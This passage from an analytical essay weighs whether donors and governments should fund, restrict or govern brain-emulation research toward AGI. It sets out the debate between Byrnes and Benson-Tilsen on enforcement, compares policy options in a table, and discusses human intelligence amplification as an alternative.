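Astera illustrates the difficulty. McCaleb wants AGI to be "safe, efficient and aligned", and criticises current AI because nobody can reliably interpret its decisions or keep its goals stable in new situations. Many critics of emulation research would agree. But he also believes that spreading work across the field serves AGI progress better than "locking insights away", and Astera Neuro plans to share its research openly and faster than journals would. If its theory of the brain is correct, less cautious developers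 will soon have it too.

Byrnes's complaint about sincere researchers who mistake dangerous work for safety research applies here too. He compares them to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power. He describes a researcher who left academic work on new kinds of AI for a training programme in AI safety, then returned to the same work at a safety-focused nonprofit, at a higher salary. Such people can even use campaigns against AI to their advantage, by telling campaigners that they dislike language models too and presenting their own new kind of AI as the safer choice.

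Benson-Tilsen accepts that the case for restraint would be much weaker if a rival had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms. In that case, an emulation project might also finish quickly enough to keep its remaining work secret.

A donor might not know when that moment had come. Astera would probably announce a discovery, but Flourish might reveal one only through a product, and companies often describe modest advances as breakthroughs. A donor could instead reconsider around 2031, the date of Flourish's five-year target. The donor would lose little by waiting until then if human emulation is decades away, but more if progress depends on specialists who need years of training.

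### Whether anyone could enforce a limit

Byrnes doubts that anyone could shut down basic AI research everywhere on Earth indefinitely. He points out that basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment, or let people make dangerous plagues in a garage, is still legal everywhere, and that nobody has the job of checking. He adds that the United States once tried to put export controls on an algorithm, probably meaning encryption software in the 1990s, but the controls were ineffective and a court found them unconstitutional.

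He also doubts that enough people would support a broad limit. He says people have warned about AI since Alan Turing, but hardly anyone cared until superintelligence seemed close. Even now, the public is open mostly to restricting the specific kind of AI that looks imminent. Regulating researchers who experiment on small models and post the results online would be far harder.

Benson-Tilsen agrees, but still hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could bring years of delay. People would still have dangerous ideas, but they might be afraid to share them and feel guilty for working on them. He doesn't expect this to last anywhere near forever. It would also require great scepticism towards researchers who present dangerous work as safety research, which he admits would not be easy to achieve.

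Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen can both be right, because Byrnes is arguing against an indefinite halt and Benson-Tilsen is hoping for extra years, though Byrnes considers even that hope very optimistic. But Byrnes's examples mostly concern work that needs few people and little equipment, and much emulation research needs more. Electron microscopes can cost millions of dollars each. By djbinder's figures, even a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million. A government or a group of major funders could notice spending that large, and researchers who depend on grants and university posts would be sensitive to stigma.

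A limit on emulation research would be hardest to enforce at the stage where it mattered most. Inspectors could find a building full of microscopes, but brain maps are probably the field's least dangerous product. Once experiments had produced data on plasticity, a few people with a modest number of chips could search the data for a learning rule, and that work would be small enough to hide. The limit would therefore have to apply to the experiments themselves.

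Stigma would also affect Flourish and Astera Neuro less than universities. Their money is already committed, and they can recruit people who disagree with the norm. In the extreme case, if only conscientious researchers obeyed the norm, they would leave the field to everyone else. But these companies rely on discoveries, methods and trained staff from universities, so stigma would probably slow them down too.

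### What each option costs and stops

Donors and governments have several options, which they can combine.

| Option | Main cost | What it could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining grants | Lost medical or safety benefits | Work that no other funder would support | Flourish, Astera Neuro and any government mapping |
| Funding only some parts | Expert review, slower progress towards emulation | The donor's own contribution to models of learning | Outsiders' use of the parts that the donor funds |
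| Holding back publication | Less outside checking and fewer medical uses | Easy copying, until staff leave or rivals catch up | Discovery itself |
| Regulation | Years of political work and some lost neuroscience | Large projects in countries that adopt the rules | Theory, small experiments and projects elsewhere |

Declining a grant is the cheapest option and the easiest to reverse, since the donor can change course if a rival succeeds. But a donor who declines has no say in how anyone does the work. Because the field is so short of money, a donor who funds it could attach conditions, such as requiring the team not to work on plasticity or to get approval before releasing a model that learns. Researchers could refuse those terms if a richer funder offered money with no conditions. Astera's openness and Flourish's wealth make such a refusal more likely.

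Decisions to publish are the hardest to undo. Nexithon Technologies writes that the male fly map released in September 2026 lets anyone run the animal's whole nervous system at home. Nobody can withdraw that map, though it does not contain the rules for how a fly learns. A team could publish maps and fast electrical models but hold back learning rules, which would preserve many of the medical uses. This would work best if several laboratories agreed to it, because a single laboratory that published the rules would gain credit and make the others' restraint pointless.

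Only regulation could force Flourish to stop. The current US administration is unlikely to try, since it wants to reduce restrictions on new technology and has just proposed a large brain-mapping programme. Broad rules could block research on depression or Alzheimer's disease that uses the same methods. A narrower rule might require a licence to build large working models of mammalian learning, but legislators would need a definition of such models that AI companies could not easily avoid.

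If a single donor can judge the science, funding some parts of the research with conditions on publication looks better than refusing to fund any of it. A donor who can't judge the science, or who shares Benson-Tilsen's distrust of grantmakers' judgement, has good reason to decline.

### What critics would fund instead

Benson-Tilsen's main alternative is to raise human intelligence by biological means, so that more capable people can work on the dangers of AI. In his 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he compares ways of doing this and appeals to donors, who he says could greatly speed up the technology. He labels the figures in its summary table "made-up numbers", so they are a poor basis for comparing costs.

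He favours reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children. In *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a list of projects for applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he says it is quite likely to work and could also reduce the risk of disease. He acknowledges that it cannot help anyone already alive and that it would be harder to improve through repeated trials than an engineering method.

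A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objects that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, which is too late if AGI arrives within 15. That child would start work between about 2046 and 2051, around when Schons's optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation. The post's reply is that AGI may be 40 or 50 years away, in which case getting enhanced people ten years sooner would still reduce the risk. This is reasonable given Benson-Tilsen's expectations about AGI, but donors who expect AGI in the 2030s would be replacing one project that arrives too late with another.

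The biological route has a clear advantage over emulation, because breeding a more intelligent generation would not require putting the brain's algorithms into a computer.

Brain-computer interfaces, another way of raising intelligence, are a partial exception because developing them may require better access to the brain. Benson-Tilsen would accept some of that risk if an interface could make people much more intelligent, though he doesn't see how one would. He also welcomes general neuroscience that might help with biological enhancement.

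More intelligent people could also build AGI sooner, as Byrnes objects. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen asks whether enhancement would raise or lower the risk from AGI. He believes it would lower the risk, but he invites counterarguments and says he might talk himself out of the work. Donors may want to know that he works on the alternative he recommends.

Research on how to govern emulation is a much cheaper alternative, and 80,000 Hours is more confident about supporting this research than about speeding up the technology. At $250,000 per person, $1 million would pay four people for a year to study licensing, publication rules and what to fund.
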